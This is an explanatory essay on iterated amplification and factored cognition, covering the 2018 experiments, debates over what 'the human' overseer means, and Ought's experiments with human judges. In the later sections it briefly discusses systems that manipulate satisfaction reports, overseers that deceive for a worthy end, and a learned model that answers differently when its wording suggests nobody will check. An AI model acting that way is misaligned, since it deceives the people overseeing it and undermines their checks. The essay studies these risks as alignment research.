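# Adding human feedback to iterated amplification: why actual human behaviour is a difficult training signal

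## How iterated amplification works, and why its first experiments had no human in them

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too big for a person to do or judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, and the person combines the replies into an answer to the hard question. The system then trains on that answer, which makes it better at helping with the next, harder question. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method with experiments on five small mathematical tasks. In those experiments, a hand-written program did the splitting and combining instead of a person, and what happens when people do it has remained a largely open question.

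### Tasks that nobody can grade

Every machine learning system needs a training signal, meaning the labels, demonstrations or rewards used to judge how well it is doing. In Go, a program can supply this signal by checking who won. For driving, people supply it by driving the car themselves or rating the system's attempts, because no program can check whether a car drives "well".

Christiano and colleagues aimed at tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network. A single person cannot take in enough of the situation to act well or to recognise good action. Their most developed example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. People can give an opinion on the designs, but it may be far from the best available judgement. Long-term results would be a better guide, but each takes about ten years to arrive.

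Developers in this position usually use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. Reported user satisfaction is a reasonable proxy for benefit to society as long as it isn't optimised very hard. A system trained to maximise it can also raise it by maintaining false appearances or manipulating the people who report it.

This difficulty has become more immediate since 2018. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who oversee AI systems have to evaluate longer and more complex outputs with every model generation. On 3,957 safety-related test items, committees of three unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time and the language model Sonnet 65.3%. The near-tie is partly due to selection, because the researchers picked tasks on which both make mistakes. Stronger evidence comes from a Google DeepMind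 study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which online raters with web access checked single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The raters averaged 75.1% accuracy, against 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. The task was not yet beyond human scale, since specially trained human raters produced the answer key, but the people who would ordinarily supply the training signal were already less accurate than the AI.

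### The overseer, the agent and the composite

In the 2018 paper, H is the overseer, which splits questions and combines answers. H is a human expert in the intended use and a program in the experiments. X, the agent, is the AI system in training. Amplify^H(X) is H and several copies of X working together on one question. H picks a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and H picks the next subquestion after seeing the reply. After a fixed number of these steps, H answers the original question.

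X then trains to give in a single step the answer that the slower composite gave, which is called distillation. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares this process to a recursive program, which needs a base case it can solve outright and a rule for reducing larger cases to smaller ones. People supply both by answering the easiest questions and showing how to split the others.

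Training consumes far more examples than a person could work through, so there is one more component, the human predictor H'. It is a model that trains to imitate H's decisions and then does most of H's work. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The training software draws a question Q, and H answers it with the help of X. The software records the whole course of the work: the subquestions Q₁, Q₂ and so on that H chose, the replies A₁, A₂ and so on from X, and H's final answer A.
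2. H' trains on these records. From the question and the replies so far, it learns to predict H's next subquestion or final answer.
3. The software draws further questions, and H' takes H's place. Amplify^H'(X) answers them, and the software keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs by supervised learning, which means that it learns to reproduce the given answer to each question.

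H appears only in the first process. X learns how H works only through H', so mistakes in the imitation become mistakes in X's training data. H has to keep providing examples throughout training because X keeps changing. X's replies to H in the tenth hour differ from those in the first, and H' needs new records of how H handles them.

At the start, X answers at random, so H gets nonsense back from subquestions and can correctly answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer, and the process repeats. At each point, H and X together are modestly better than X alone, and that gap provides the training signal. If the process works, the final X approximates the output of an enormous team of copies of H, although it may reach its answers differently. Questions are split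 into subquestions only to produce training data, and the finished system answers them without splitting.

Christiano calls the ideal form of such a team HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question and may consult copies of themselves, each of whom may consult further copies, without end. It is a model of what amplification approaches, and no one could build it. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training X to imitate the composite leads to HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time.

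### One question by hand

The simplest of the 2018 tasks is small enough to follow on paper. A permutation σ rearranges a set, sending each element to exactly one element and no two elements to the same place. Here is one on the numbers 1 to 8:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Writing σ²(x) means applying σ twice, σ³(x) three times, and so on. The question is: what is σ⁶(1)?

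H can see the table only one entry at a time. When it asks for an entry, such as σ(4), the software returns the correct value without involving X. Christiano and colleagues call these primitive questions. H follows a rule for all other questions. It splits an even power into two equal halves, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and handles an odd power the same way with one extra application of σ, σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

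To find σ⁶(1), H splits the six steps into two sets of three and first asks X for σ³(1). The correct reply is 8, because σ takes 1 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 8. H then asks for σ³(8). The correct reply is 4, because σ takes 8 to 3, 3 to 1 and 1 to 4. H returns 4 as the value of σ⁶(1). Applying σ one step at a time confirms this, giving 4, 6, 8, 3, 1 and then 4.

This fails if H relies on an untrained X, which might reply 5 to the first subquestion. H's rule would carry the 5 into the second, and the composite's answer would be worthless. But H needs no help with squares and cubes, which take two or three lookups, so the composite gets σ² and σ³ right from the beginning, and X learns them. The composite can then compute σ⁴ to σ⁷, since each splits into squares or cubes with at most one lookup left over. The next round covers σ⁸ to σ¹⁵, and the fifth reaches σ³² to σ⁶³. Working out σ⁶³(x) by splitting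 all the way down takes 63 lookups, while a trained X answers in one step. Apart from lookups, H only ever halves a number and passes on a reply.

### The transit question

The appendix to the 2018 paper sketches how a person might use the same procedure to decide which of two transit designs a city should build. H could ask which design is more useful, which has the higher total cost, and what could go wrong with each. Each of these questions splits again. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of passengers each design serves well or badly, how many people are likely to use it, and its delays, speeds and waiting times. Total cost includes construction, maintenance, disruption during the work, and effects on the landscape. Lower-level questions include what comparable projects cost and how many people use the present system, a figure that needs correcting for measurement errors.

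Suppose the replies show that the first design carries more passengers, while the second is cheaper and tears up fewer streets. In the permutation task, an identity guarantees that H's way of combining the replies is right, but no such guarantee exists for comparing the two designs. H has to decide how much a shorter commute is worth against a year of roadworks, what risks are acceptable, and how heavily to weigh costs in the distant future against those of next year. The paper calls these value judgements.

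Iterated amplification has no external score for a good answer. It otherwise resembles game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, where the rules of the game determine who has won. Its objective is implicit in how H splits questions and weighs replies, and the hope is that X picks up those values while learning to do the work. If H weighs replies badly, nothing outside H corrects the error. For example, if the person in the transit case habitually forgets passengers who travel at night, X learns a notion of a good transit system that leaves them out.

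The method also assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X gets better results than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that this assumption is weaker than it seems. The teamwork may be very inefficient, because the composite still provides a usable signal if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, so the task need not suit parallel work. They have no careers or rival interests to manage. Human organisations have all of these problems and still often outperform individuals. The point about inefficiency answers the most obvious objection. The comparison with organisations is suggestive at best, because the success of firms and ministries is little evidence that a particular question can be answered in pieces. Evans and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the method and wanted more people to work on it, called it a "strong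 assumption" that humans can split every task into slightly easier ones.

### Five tasks and a script

The 2018 experiments used five tasks with known solutions, and a program written for each task played H. The sizes below are the largest X had to handle.

| Task | What X has to work with | Question | How the script splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation of 64 elements | What is σᵏ(x), for k up to 63? | Halve the power |
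| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z), and a table of f | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition, ask for y and z, look up f |
| Wildcard search | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | What is the sum over all strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two results |
| Shortest path | A network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there |
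| Union find | 64 points in separate trees, with one labelled point in each tree | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask the same question about that point |

Solving any of these by following the script's splits all the way down is inefficient, so X had to learn a direct way to find answers that H could reach only piece by piece.

The experiments compared iterated amplification with supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trained on the true answers. Iterated amplification trained without the true answers to the full questions, but it solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question, because generating one answer took between three and ten calls to X and to H'. The team aimed to match supervised learning and did not expect to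 beat it, since the supervised model had the true answers. Iterated amplification also used only tens of thousands of decisions from H, while the supervised model used tens of millions of labelled examples.

The result matters more than the toy tasks suggest, because X was learning from answers it had helped to produce, and those answers kept changing as it learned. Training could easily have drifted toward confident wrong answers, but it didn't. To reduce that risk, the experiments used an average of X's recent versions inside the composite, which early experiments suggested made training more stable. They also started with problems of size 8 and raised the size whenever X predicted at least 85% of the composite's answers correctly. (The supervised model needed a similar progression to learn in reasonable time.) When accuracy on permutations was tracked level by level, X was always somewhat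 less accurate than the composite it was imitating. The composite at one level was slightly less accurate than X at the level below, because each correct answer from the composite depends on several correct replies from X.

Some of the stability came from the scripts. When H is asked for the distance from x to y in the shortest-path task, it asks X for the first point on the route and checks that this point is adjacent to x. If it isn't, H returns a question mark instead of a distance. When H is asked for the first point itself, it puts the same question to X, takes the reply and another candidate, which is sometimes a random neighbour of x, and discards any that is not adjacent to x. If both pass, H asks X how far each one is from y and keeps the closer. Each comparison improves X's answer a little. H was therefore a careful supervisor that checked X's replies about the route whenever a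 lookup could test them.

### What the experiments left out

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the untidy decompositions that people would produce. They listed three further simplifications. All five tasks had answers that a program could compute, which made the results easy to check, but the method is meant for tasks without such answers. X learned by imitation, whereas many important applications would probably call for training by reward. The researchers could also decide in advance which questions X would practise on.

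That last simplification matters because X is useful to H only on the kinds of question it has practised, so its training has to cover every subquestion H might ask as well as the questions people want answered. This is easy with permutations. The researchers sampled the powers so that 2 and 3 together came up as often as the whole range from 32 to 63, and every half that the script could ask for was well represented. Nobody could list every subquestion a transit planner might ask, since the planner may think of flood risk, school timetables or a strike ten years ago.

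The scripted H also had properties that no person has. It was built to split questions correctly. It followed the same rules every time, even where a rule called for a random choice, and the wording of a reply could not sway it. Two competent planners would split the transit question differently and weigh the replies differently, and one planner might well do so on different days. The experiments show that an objective can be preserved through many rounds of training when H's decisions express it exactly. They could not test whether a person's decisions express any single objective, or how much of it the same training would preserve.

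OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement of 22 October 2018, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*. Christiano and Amodei wrote there that "using an actual human as training signal introduces complications", and that they had not yet done it but planned to later. They did not say what the complications were. Readers could easily miss the admission, because the paragraph before it describes the "implementation" as one in which people demonstrate small tasks and break up larger ones. The post does describe two things people would have to be able to do. Given a piece of a task, they must be able to identify its smaller components, so that "defend a collection of servers and routers" becomes a question about the servers, another about the routers, and a third about how attacks on the two might interact. They must also be able to do the smallest pieces themselves, such as saying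 whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

Progress on the human version was slow. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of only one paper that had implemented the method, the original one, and of no published research that applied it to questions in ordinary language. Six years later, Jain and colleagues still listed it among the techniques that no one had evaluated on realistic tasks. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) applies the method's name to language models that train on their own longer reasoning, with no person splitting the questions.

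One project comes close enough to make the verdict of Jain and colleagues look a little harsh. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a team at OpenAI used human feedback to train a model on a large and realistic task, summarising whole books, and described the approach as a specific form of iterated amplification. But the researchers fixed the decomposition beforehand, so that the model summarised passages and then summarised the summaries. People judged and wrote summaries but never had to decide how to split a question. The researchers also started training from the smallest pieces instead of using the entire tree.

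## What "the human" stands for: ideal judgement, a rulebook, or people at work

It is hard to say whether OpenAI's book-summary model learned the judgement of the people who wrote and judged the summaries or of the researchers who decided how to divide each book. The human, H, in iterated amplification is similarly unclear, because writers on the method use the letter for at least three different things. An argument that works for one can fail for another.

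The human, H, can mean a person's considered judgement, reached with enough time, help and care. It can also mean a set of rules that a person merely carries out, or the recorded behaviour of people hired by a developer, who work with a page of instructions, a time limit and a reviewer who checks some of their work.

### Judgement at its best

Ideal judgement is the oldest of the three meanings. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), Christiano calls HCH the best way he knows to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he adds that it has plenty of problems. He hopes that a version someone could build would stay in line with that judgement, at least if the person in HCH is "suitably prudent and wise".

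The specification is precise only once someone has chosen the person and decided how long each copy may think. Hugh gives different answers with ten minutes than with a whole day. Even then, the definition may not determine a single answer. Suppose Hugh is asked whether a passenger forecast is reliable, passes the question unchanged to the next copy and repeats the reply. If every copy does the same, the definition allows them all to answer "yes" or all to answer "no". When a reader raised a problem of this kind, Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions unless the chain of questions ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

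One repair is for Hugh to ask only questions smaller than the one he received. The permutation script did this by halving the power. A transit planner has no comparable number to reduce, so deciding which questions are smaller already takes judgement.

Christiano also expected a trade-off between caution and ability. If Hugh is more guarded, the system is more likely to reflect his interests but can do less. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could have both.

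### The people who supply the data

Nobody can collect training data from an ideal, so a developer who wants records of H has to get them from actual people. *AAPOR short course 2026*, a set of teaching slides, lists who labels training data now. Crowdworkers are fast and cheap, but their quality and training vary. Doctors, lawyers and other experts do better work but are expensive and scarce. Researchers and graduate students label small academic datasets. The slides also list language models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so some data presented as human may not come from people.

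Quality checks also change H, because "the human" then means the people who passed. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in two steps to find dependable people for difficult work such as evaluating automatic summaries. They studied workers with high agreement. Such screening is a sensible way to avoid paying for careless answers, but if the test rewards agreement, the one planner who remembers the night buses could fail it.

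### One transit question, three sets of records

A choice between two transit designs shows how much the three meanings of H can differ. Suppose that, according to X, the first design would carry 40,000 passengers a day and cost €900 million, while the second would carry 34,000 and cost €700 million. H must now ask another subquestion or give an answer.

A prudent person with several days to decide might ask who the 6,000 extra passengers are. X replies that most of them work night shifts and have no other way to get to work. The person chooses the first design, and H' trains on a record in which the choice depended on the answer to an unusual question.

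Now suppose H follows a rulebook in which the rule is to divide each design's cost by its number of daily passengers and choose the design with the lower figure. The first design costs €22,500 per daily passenger and the second about €20,600, so H picks the second. Everyone who applies the rule correctly leaves the same record. Nobody asks about the 6,000 unless the rulebook includes that question.

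A hired planner has twenty minutes for the task, and a reviewer reads one in ten of her records. She has no time for another subquestion. She chooses the first design because its high passenger count is easy to defend if the reviewer asks.

Her answer is the same as the prudent person's, so checking only final answers would reveal no problem. But H' trains on the whole record, and from hers it learns to stop early and judge designs by passenger numbers. The difference would appear with the next pair of designs if the extra passengers were tourists who could just as easily walk. X would then train on whichever habit H' had learned.

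### Saunders's three models

William Saunders, who co-wrote the 2019 project list with Evans and colleagues, drew a similar distinction because he thought people might trust HCH for the wrong reason. His three models involve a worker called Bob and a team of safety researchers led by Alice.

| Model | How it answers questions | Why one might trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Bob sees one question, thinks briefly, and either answers it or sends subquestions to other workers | Bob means well, thinks in human concepts and writes in ordinary language that others can monitor |
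| Lookup Table | Alice's team writes down 100 million possible questions, the subquestions for each, and simple code that combines the replies | The team knows about AI safety, can prove things about the table and can show that it works in practice |
| Overseer's Manual | Alice's team writes a manual on splitting questions safely; Bob studies it and applies it while the team monitors his work | The team has the same expertise, and has run enough experiments to know what people like Bob will do with the manual |

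The manual model includes Bob only because the full table would be too long to write. Saunders compares him to a translator. Nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but a trained person can translate any one of them on request. The result depends much more on how well Alice's team prepared than on Bob's good character.

Saunders thought the Mechanical Turk model gave an incomplete reason for trust. A growing tree of well-meaning Bobs might deliberately or accidentally hand control to an unsafe process, and no one in the model is responsible for considering that risk in advance. He wanted the case for safety to include the researchers' design work, but left open how much of that work was necessary.

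Wei Dai pointed out that this gives up part of the appeal of Christiano's approach, which was that the system would learn to reason in ways people endorse. Researchers would not have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they built it. Dai asked whether they would be back to doing that if Bob merely unpacks a table they wrote.

Saunders conceded the point "to some extent". Bob can still notice a typing error and answer the question the sender meant, but the table fails unless the team has added misspelt versions of the question. The team could also add a thousand sanity checks. Saunders thought this might be easier than designing a reasoning system from first principles, but the team would still need a way to correct every kind of faulty reasoning.

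Dai's objection seems to me stronger than Saunders's position, and Saunders had already come close to it himself. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) considered an overseer who sees only inputs from a finite set, a limit meant to keep out inputs that could corrupt a person.

Developers could write down that overseer's response to every input and use the list in place of the person. Saunders concluded that such a system no longer learns to reason from humans. Instead, people first work out an explicit way to reason, and the AI system learns the result. This loses some of what people know, because when they see a whole task they draw on knowledge they cannot spell out. If Bob takes the bus home at midnight, for example, he may think of the night service without any instruction, but a manual would cover it only if someone on Alice's team had thought of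 it.

### The safety argument, premise by premise

The informal case for trusting a system trained on a tree of people has three premises:

1. Each person in the tree means well.
2. Good intentions at each step carry over to the whole tree.
3. Training copies the whole tree faithfully into X.

If all three hold, X should answer as a large group of well-meaning people would. Each premise has drawn a serious objection.

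In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session with Christiano, Joe Collman challenged the claim that each person means well. He worried that every H has preferences it values above the task in hand. A planner with enormous computing power behind her might decide that a question about bus stops is a poor use of it. She could do more good by telling the questioner something else that is true and important, or even by deceiving the questioner for a worthy end. Collman predicted that every H would abandon the task given a strong enough incentive. He was more confident of this for rational, altruistic people, whom a developer would most like to hire.

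Good parts can fail to produce a good whole even without any such temptation. Saunders gives the example of a person who has to work out what action a user wants. The person splits this into two sensible-looking subquestions, "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Even if both get careful answers, the first answer is only an approximate model of the user's values, and the second is the action that scores highest on that model, so the tree optimises for the wrong thing where the model is wrong.

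Christiano has said that his optimism depends on there being no pressure on the tree to go wrong, not on good parts always making a good whole. That is a more plausible claim, but in Saunders's example a well-meaning person creates the pressure by asking for the action that scores best on a faulty measure. Theory does little to settle the question. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, which discusses an earlier version of the method, points out that an analysis would have to model people as agents with limited computing power. At the time, there was no such model in which a scheme like HCH would work.

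The premise about faithful copying concerns a different kind of failure. A commenter on Saunders's 2018 post distinguishes defining a target for good behaviour from hitting it. He says iterated amplification had looked to him like real progress on defining the target, but he was far more worried about hitting it. He thought failure there was the most likely reason researchers might one day have to announce that they could not make aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what people want.

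Collman's question in the *AMA* suggests that a perfect copy could be a problem too. The best predictor of H's output would account for H's enthusiasm, focus, effort and frustration, so it would also predict when H would stop answering directly. If H would deceive in some situation, a faithful copy would deceive there as well. A developer might prefer a copy that departs from H in those situations, but would then need a reason other than H's good intentions to trust how it departs.

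### Christiano's reply: H as a managed process

Christiano answered that he mostly did not see this as a major issue. He had in mind something like the way AI developers already work with outside contractors, whereas Collman had pictured a person isolated from the world. Contractors talk with the people building the model about the labelling process, the values it might reflect and the cases on which they disagree. The developers collect data on the kinds of question that matter, so the argument does not rely on guessing what H would do in some remote situation. If a model's outputs began to include threats or offers of bribes, real contractors would be reading them, and the team could flag the model, coach the contractors and talk through the difficult cases.

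This is a good answer to the familiar management problem of careless or reluctant workers, but it also changes what H means. In 2016, Christiano's hope depended on a prudent and wise person. In 2021, he said the people in the process "don't need to be super creative or wise", because they only help construct a process that responds properly to evidence. The trust has moved from that person to the people who run the process, much as it moved from Bob to Alice's team.

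Christiano also said that H makes few value judgements, since the larger process handles most of them. The transit example only partly supports this. The appendix by Christiano and colleagues shows how to break up one value judgement, the choice between costs now and costs in the distant future. H can ask about interest rates on debt, the returns on other uses of the money, and "our intrinsic time preferences". Interest rates and returns are matters of fact, but the question about time preferences is still a value judgement, though a narrower one. Splitting a question can make a value judgement easier to see and discuss, but someone still has to make it.

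Christiano said that his team thought a lot about systematic gaps between what contractors do and what developers want. These gaps could easily be worse than random errors, but developers can monitor them, and he thought such errors were still far from the kind that make the whole system harmful. He thought most of H's mistakes would not lead the tree to pursue some large goal of its own. The issue he took most seriously was whether heavily optimised outputs from a machine learning system could push H into harmful behaviour.

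Christiano is probably right that most errors are not dangerous in this sense. If a planner forgets night passengers, the resulting AI system will recommend worse transit systems, but it won't deliberately work against the city. Monitoring will catch the mistake only if the reviewers themselves remember night passengers. How such mistakes build up across many questions is a separate matter, which his reply did not try to settle.

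Collman conceded that he had been thinking too much of an isolated human and too little of a human process, but he thought a significant issue remained. Developers want to convey some lesson to the system, but they actually convey the "output of human process aiming to convey" it. He was less concerned about the bias itself than about what a capable learner could infer from its pattern about the people who produced it.

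The hired planner shows how this might happen. Her records lean towards answers that are easy to defend to a reviewer. They fit the model "choose the better transit system, with some mistakes", but they also fit "write what a contractor would write when someone may be checking". The two models could give nearly the same answers throughout training and differ later, on a question whose wording suggests that nobody will check. Collman himself thought a version of this seemed unsafe. If part of H gives direct answers only to avoid being thrown off the project, X is learning from a partly deceptive process. He also held that when H can reply in free text, every decision is an implicit value judgement, even if nobody asked H about values.

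Collman said his thinking was too confused to go much beyond handwaving, and that the worry might disappear on closer inspection. Neither he nor Christiano had experimental evidence. Researchers could begin to separate their views by training H' on records from people who know when a reviewer will look, then testing whether its decisions change with cues about review.

### Why not infer what people want?

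Behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to account for this by observing what a person does and inferring the reward function, the measure of success, that the person seems to be pursuing. A separate system can then pursue that reward more competently than the person did.

People make mistakes, so inferring their preferences from their choices requires a model of how they make them. A planner who never provides for night passengers may not care about them, or she may care and keep forgetting. Her choices are the same in both cases, but in the second case a system that served her real preferences would run night buses. More observations of the same kind do not help, because in principle every choice she makes fits two planners equally well: a flawless one with one set of aims, and one with exactly the opposite aims who gets everything wrong.

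Christiano and colleagues argue that to learn a reward function for a task that is too hard for people, inverse reinforcement learning has to predict what people would prefer if they were free of their cognitive limits. That requires an accurate model of human thought, which would be extremely complex. Nobody could identify the correct model from data, because nobody ever observes the true preferences to check it against.

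Iterated amplification does not use that model. H' learns to do what the planner did, whether she forgot the night passengers or did not care about them. This avoids a problem that may have no solution, but it also removes the distinction between a preference and a mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning can at least represent the possibility that the planner was wrong, whereas amplification takes what she does with the help of X as the target.

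Christiano's remedy is to improve the behaviour. In the *AMA* he said that one might as well ask people directly whether something is good. He did not expect realistic versions of inverse reinforcement learning to fix the cases in which people answer wrongly, and he preferred to help them answer better. In the transit case, the help would be a subquestion such as "Which passengers does this design leave out?" If the reply reminds the planner of the night shift and she changes her mind, the mistake never reaches the training data. If she reads the reply and still leaves those passengers out, X learns that leaving them out is correct.

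## Whether people can split a question for others who cannot see the whole

The subquestion "Which passengers does this design leave out?" can correct a planner's mistake only if she thinks to ask it and someone else can answer it usefully. In iterated amplification, a fresh copy of the model X answers. The copy receives only the subquestion, not the planner's original question, her reasons for asking, or earlier replies, so the subquestion has to include anything the copy needs to know about her purpose.

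### Why the script had it easy

The permutation script easily met this condition. "What is σ³(1)?" has the same meaning and the same correct answer whether H is working out σ⁶(1) or σ⁷(1).

The most useful reply to a planner can depend on why she is asking. Suppose she asks how accurate the passenger forecasts are, and X replies that they are accurate to within 10%. That would be enough for someone setting a budget, but she wants to know whether the first design would carry more people than the second. The forecasts are 40,000 a day for the first and 34,000 for the second, so an error of 10% either way gives overlapping ranges of 36,000 to 44,000 and 30,600 to 37,400. She should have asked how likely the first design is to carry more passengers than the second. She left out the comparison because it was so obvious to her that she didn't notice X didn't know about it.

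Developers now address some wording problems with simple rules in the instructions for language models that split questions. *Chain-of-Query* (2025), a system for answering questions about tables, forbids pronouns that refer to something in another subquestion. *DeFT-RAG* (2026), which splits questions for document searches, advises the model to find out which of two people is older by asking for their dates of birth, because documents state those directly. Rules like these catch faults visible in the subquestion itself. They would not have helped the planner, who asked for the wrong thing in a clear and complete question.

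Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. An experienced planner may see that a station is in the wrong place without being able to say which features of the map show it, so she cannot ask anyone else to look for them. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on these questions at the research organisation Ought, raised a similar case in 2018. Someone who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved many simpler ones and learned concepts from them. A crowd of people with fifteen minutes each would have to replace that learning with written notes, and Stuhlmüller was not sure how they could do it.

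H may not see the whole either. Christiano and colleagues wanted the method to work on material such as a hundred-page design document, which H would consult in small parts. They hoped H could split a question about the document without reading all of it. Suppose H is comparing transit designs, and page 83 mentions that one of them closes the only bridge ambulances can use. If H asks about cost and passenger numbers, H will miss the closure unless a general search for risks happens to reach page 83.

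### Producing an answer and judging one

Ought, a non-profit, ran the main experiments on whether people can split a question for others who cannot see the whole. It used the term factored cognition for solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people who mostly lack the context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment much like HCH, in which each person has fifteen minutes and the help of up to 100 fast copies of themselves. The experiments used other people in place of the copies.

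In factored generation, people produce an answer by splitting the task among participants who each see only a part. In factored evaluation, they split up the work of judging an answer someone else has produced. Ought illustrated the difference with an exercise about the nouns in a sentence. Participants in factored generation have to list the nouns, while those in factored evaluation have to say whether "dog" or "cat" better answers the request for that list.

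Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives a harder case, in which someone must choose between glasses and laser eye surgery. One expert advises against surgery because of possible complications. Another recommends it because it will pay for itself within ten years. The person judging them cannot tell who is right, so she asks which factors to consider. One reply lists appearance and effectiveness, and another lists fraud and mutations. She cannot tell which list is better either, but she can ask which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, and check the replies by reading the posts. That helps her choose between the lists, and the better list helps her choose between the experts.

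The scripts of 2018 did factored generation, and Ought started there too.

### Ninety seconds at a time

By July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests in which one person did all the splitting. These tests hide the difficulty, because the person answering a subquestion remembers why they asked it. The team planned to find out how much harder the work became when different people did the parts in isolation.

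Ought then held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In nearly all of them, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Each person opened a workspace containing one question and usually had 90 seconds to reply, make notes or pass subquestions to others. Ought reported that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split, about twelve times as long. The groups therefore finished only a few questions.

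Some of this was due to the set-up. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so the team came to prefer limits on how much each person could read and write, such as 400 characters. Participants also had no settled conventions on basic matters, such as whether to hand back time they could not use. To save labour, the team added "oracles", participants with full background information who answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The team was confident that its participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably, but thought it had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

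That seems a fair reading of about 50 hours of work, some of which was discussion. Iterated amplification uses the splits only to produce training data, so the twelvefold overhead matters less than it appears to. A more serious limitation is that the answer to an SAT question lies in a short passage, and any participant who could see the passage could have answered alone. The sessions therefore measured how much isolation hindered people on questions that did not need splitting.

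### The relay

In a second experiment, between September and November 2018, programmers took ten-minute turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both insight and working code. Each player left notes and code for the next, who had not seen any of the earlier work. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work.

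The relays solved only four of the 40 problems, but this result is hard to interpret. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so many problems would have remained unsolved even if nothing had been lost in changing players. Ought had also noted in an earlier tally that not all the participants could have solved such problems alone. In one of the 36 failures, the answer was off by only a hundred-millionth.

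The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on one problem. An early player had written a line of code that set a digit incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Nobody could find it in ten minutes because, as a participant later explained, finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program.

The same participant described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and using the whole turn to read it. Players made progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. The primality test works as a subtask because, like "What is σ³(1)?", it means the same thing wherever it comes up. Finding the bug does not work as a subtask, because the player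 has to know what the program should do.

The relay also differed from Ought's other experiments in that players could see the original problem. They could see everything their predecessors had written too, and lacked only the time to take it in. Goldhaber later said that the experiment had not been particularly informative about the larger question, because the failures might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

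### A judge who can read 650 characters

In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation, partly because it had found that splitting any interesting task produced enormous trees of work. It also argued that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and that there is no need to rebuild experts' abilities out of small pieces if they can already produce good answers. Another reason concerns how to train a system that cannot copy people exactly, which is part of the choice between imitation and reward.

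In the new experiments, a weak judge had to choose between answers from better-informed experts. The judge might have to decide what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other gave a false but plausible one and tried to get the judge to choose it. The judge did not know which expert was honest and could ask up to six questions before deciding. Neither expert could lie about what was written at a given place in the text, so the judge could rely only on quotations.

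Each question started the game again with a new judge. If the first judge asked whether the reviewer liked the singing, both experts replied, and a second judge, who had not read the review either, had to decide which reply was honest. That judge could ask further questions in the same way. A branch ended when a judge chose between two replies without asking anything, perhaps because a quotation showed which one was honest.

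Ought hoped that people would work out good questioning strategies by playing to win, but they did not. Many of the strategies players tried depended on the rules of the game or the habits of album reviewers, and would not have carried over to other subjects. Ought's own staff also found it hard to devise good strategies. The team concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, needed to work on the problem for long stretches.

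Ought collected several ideas, including breaking each answer into separate claims and asking for evidence on each, and having the experts set out a complete argument in a standard format before any questioning began. Christiano and Saunders suggested that the judge should always ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between their answers, and then follow it. But the malicious expert proposes a procedure too, so another judge has to choose between the procedures. Ought thought that none of the strategies was sufficient on its own.

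The trees also grew very large here. In an extreme case, judges asked 42 subquestions, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments, and the first judge still had no answer after more than two months.

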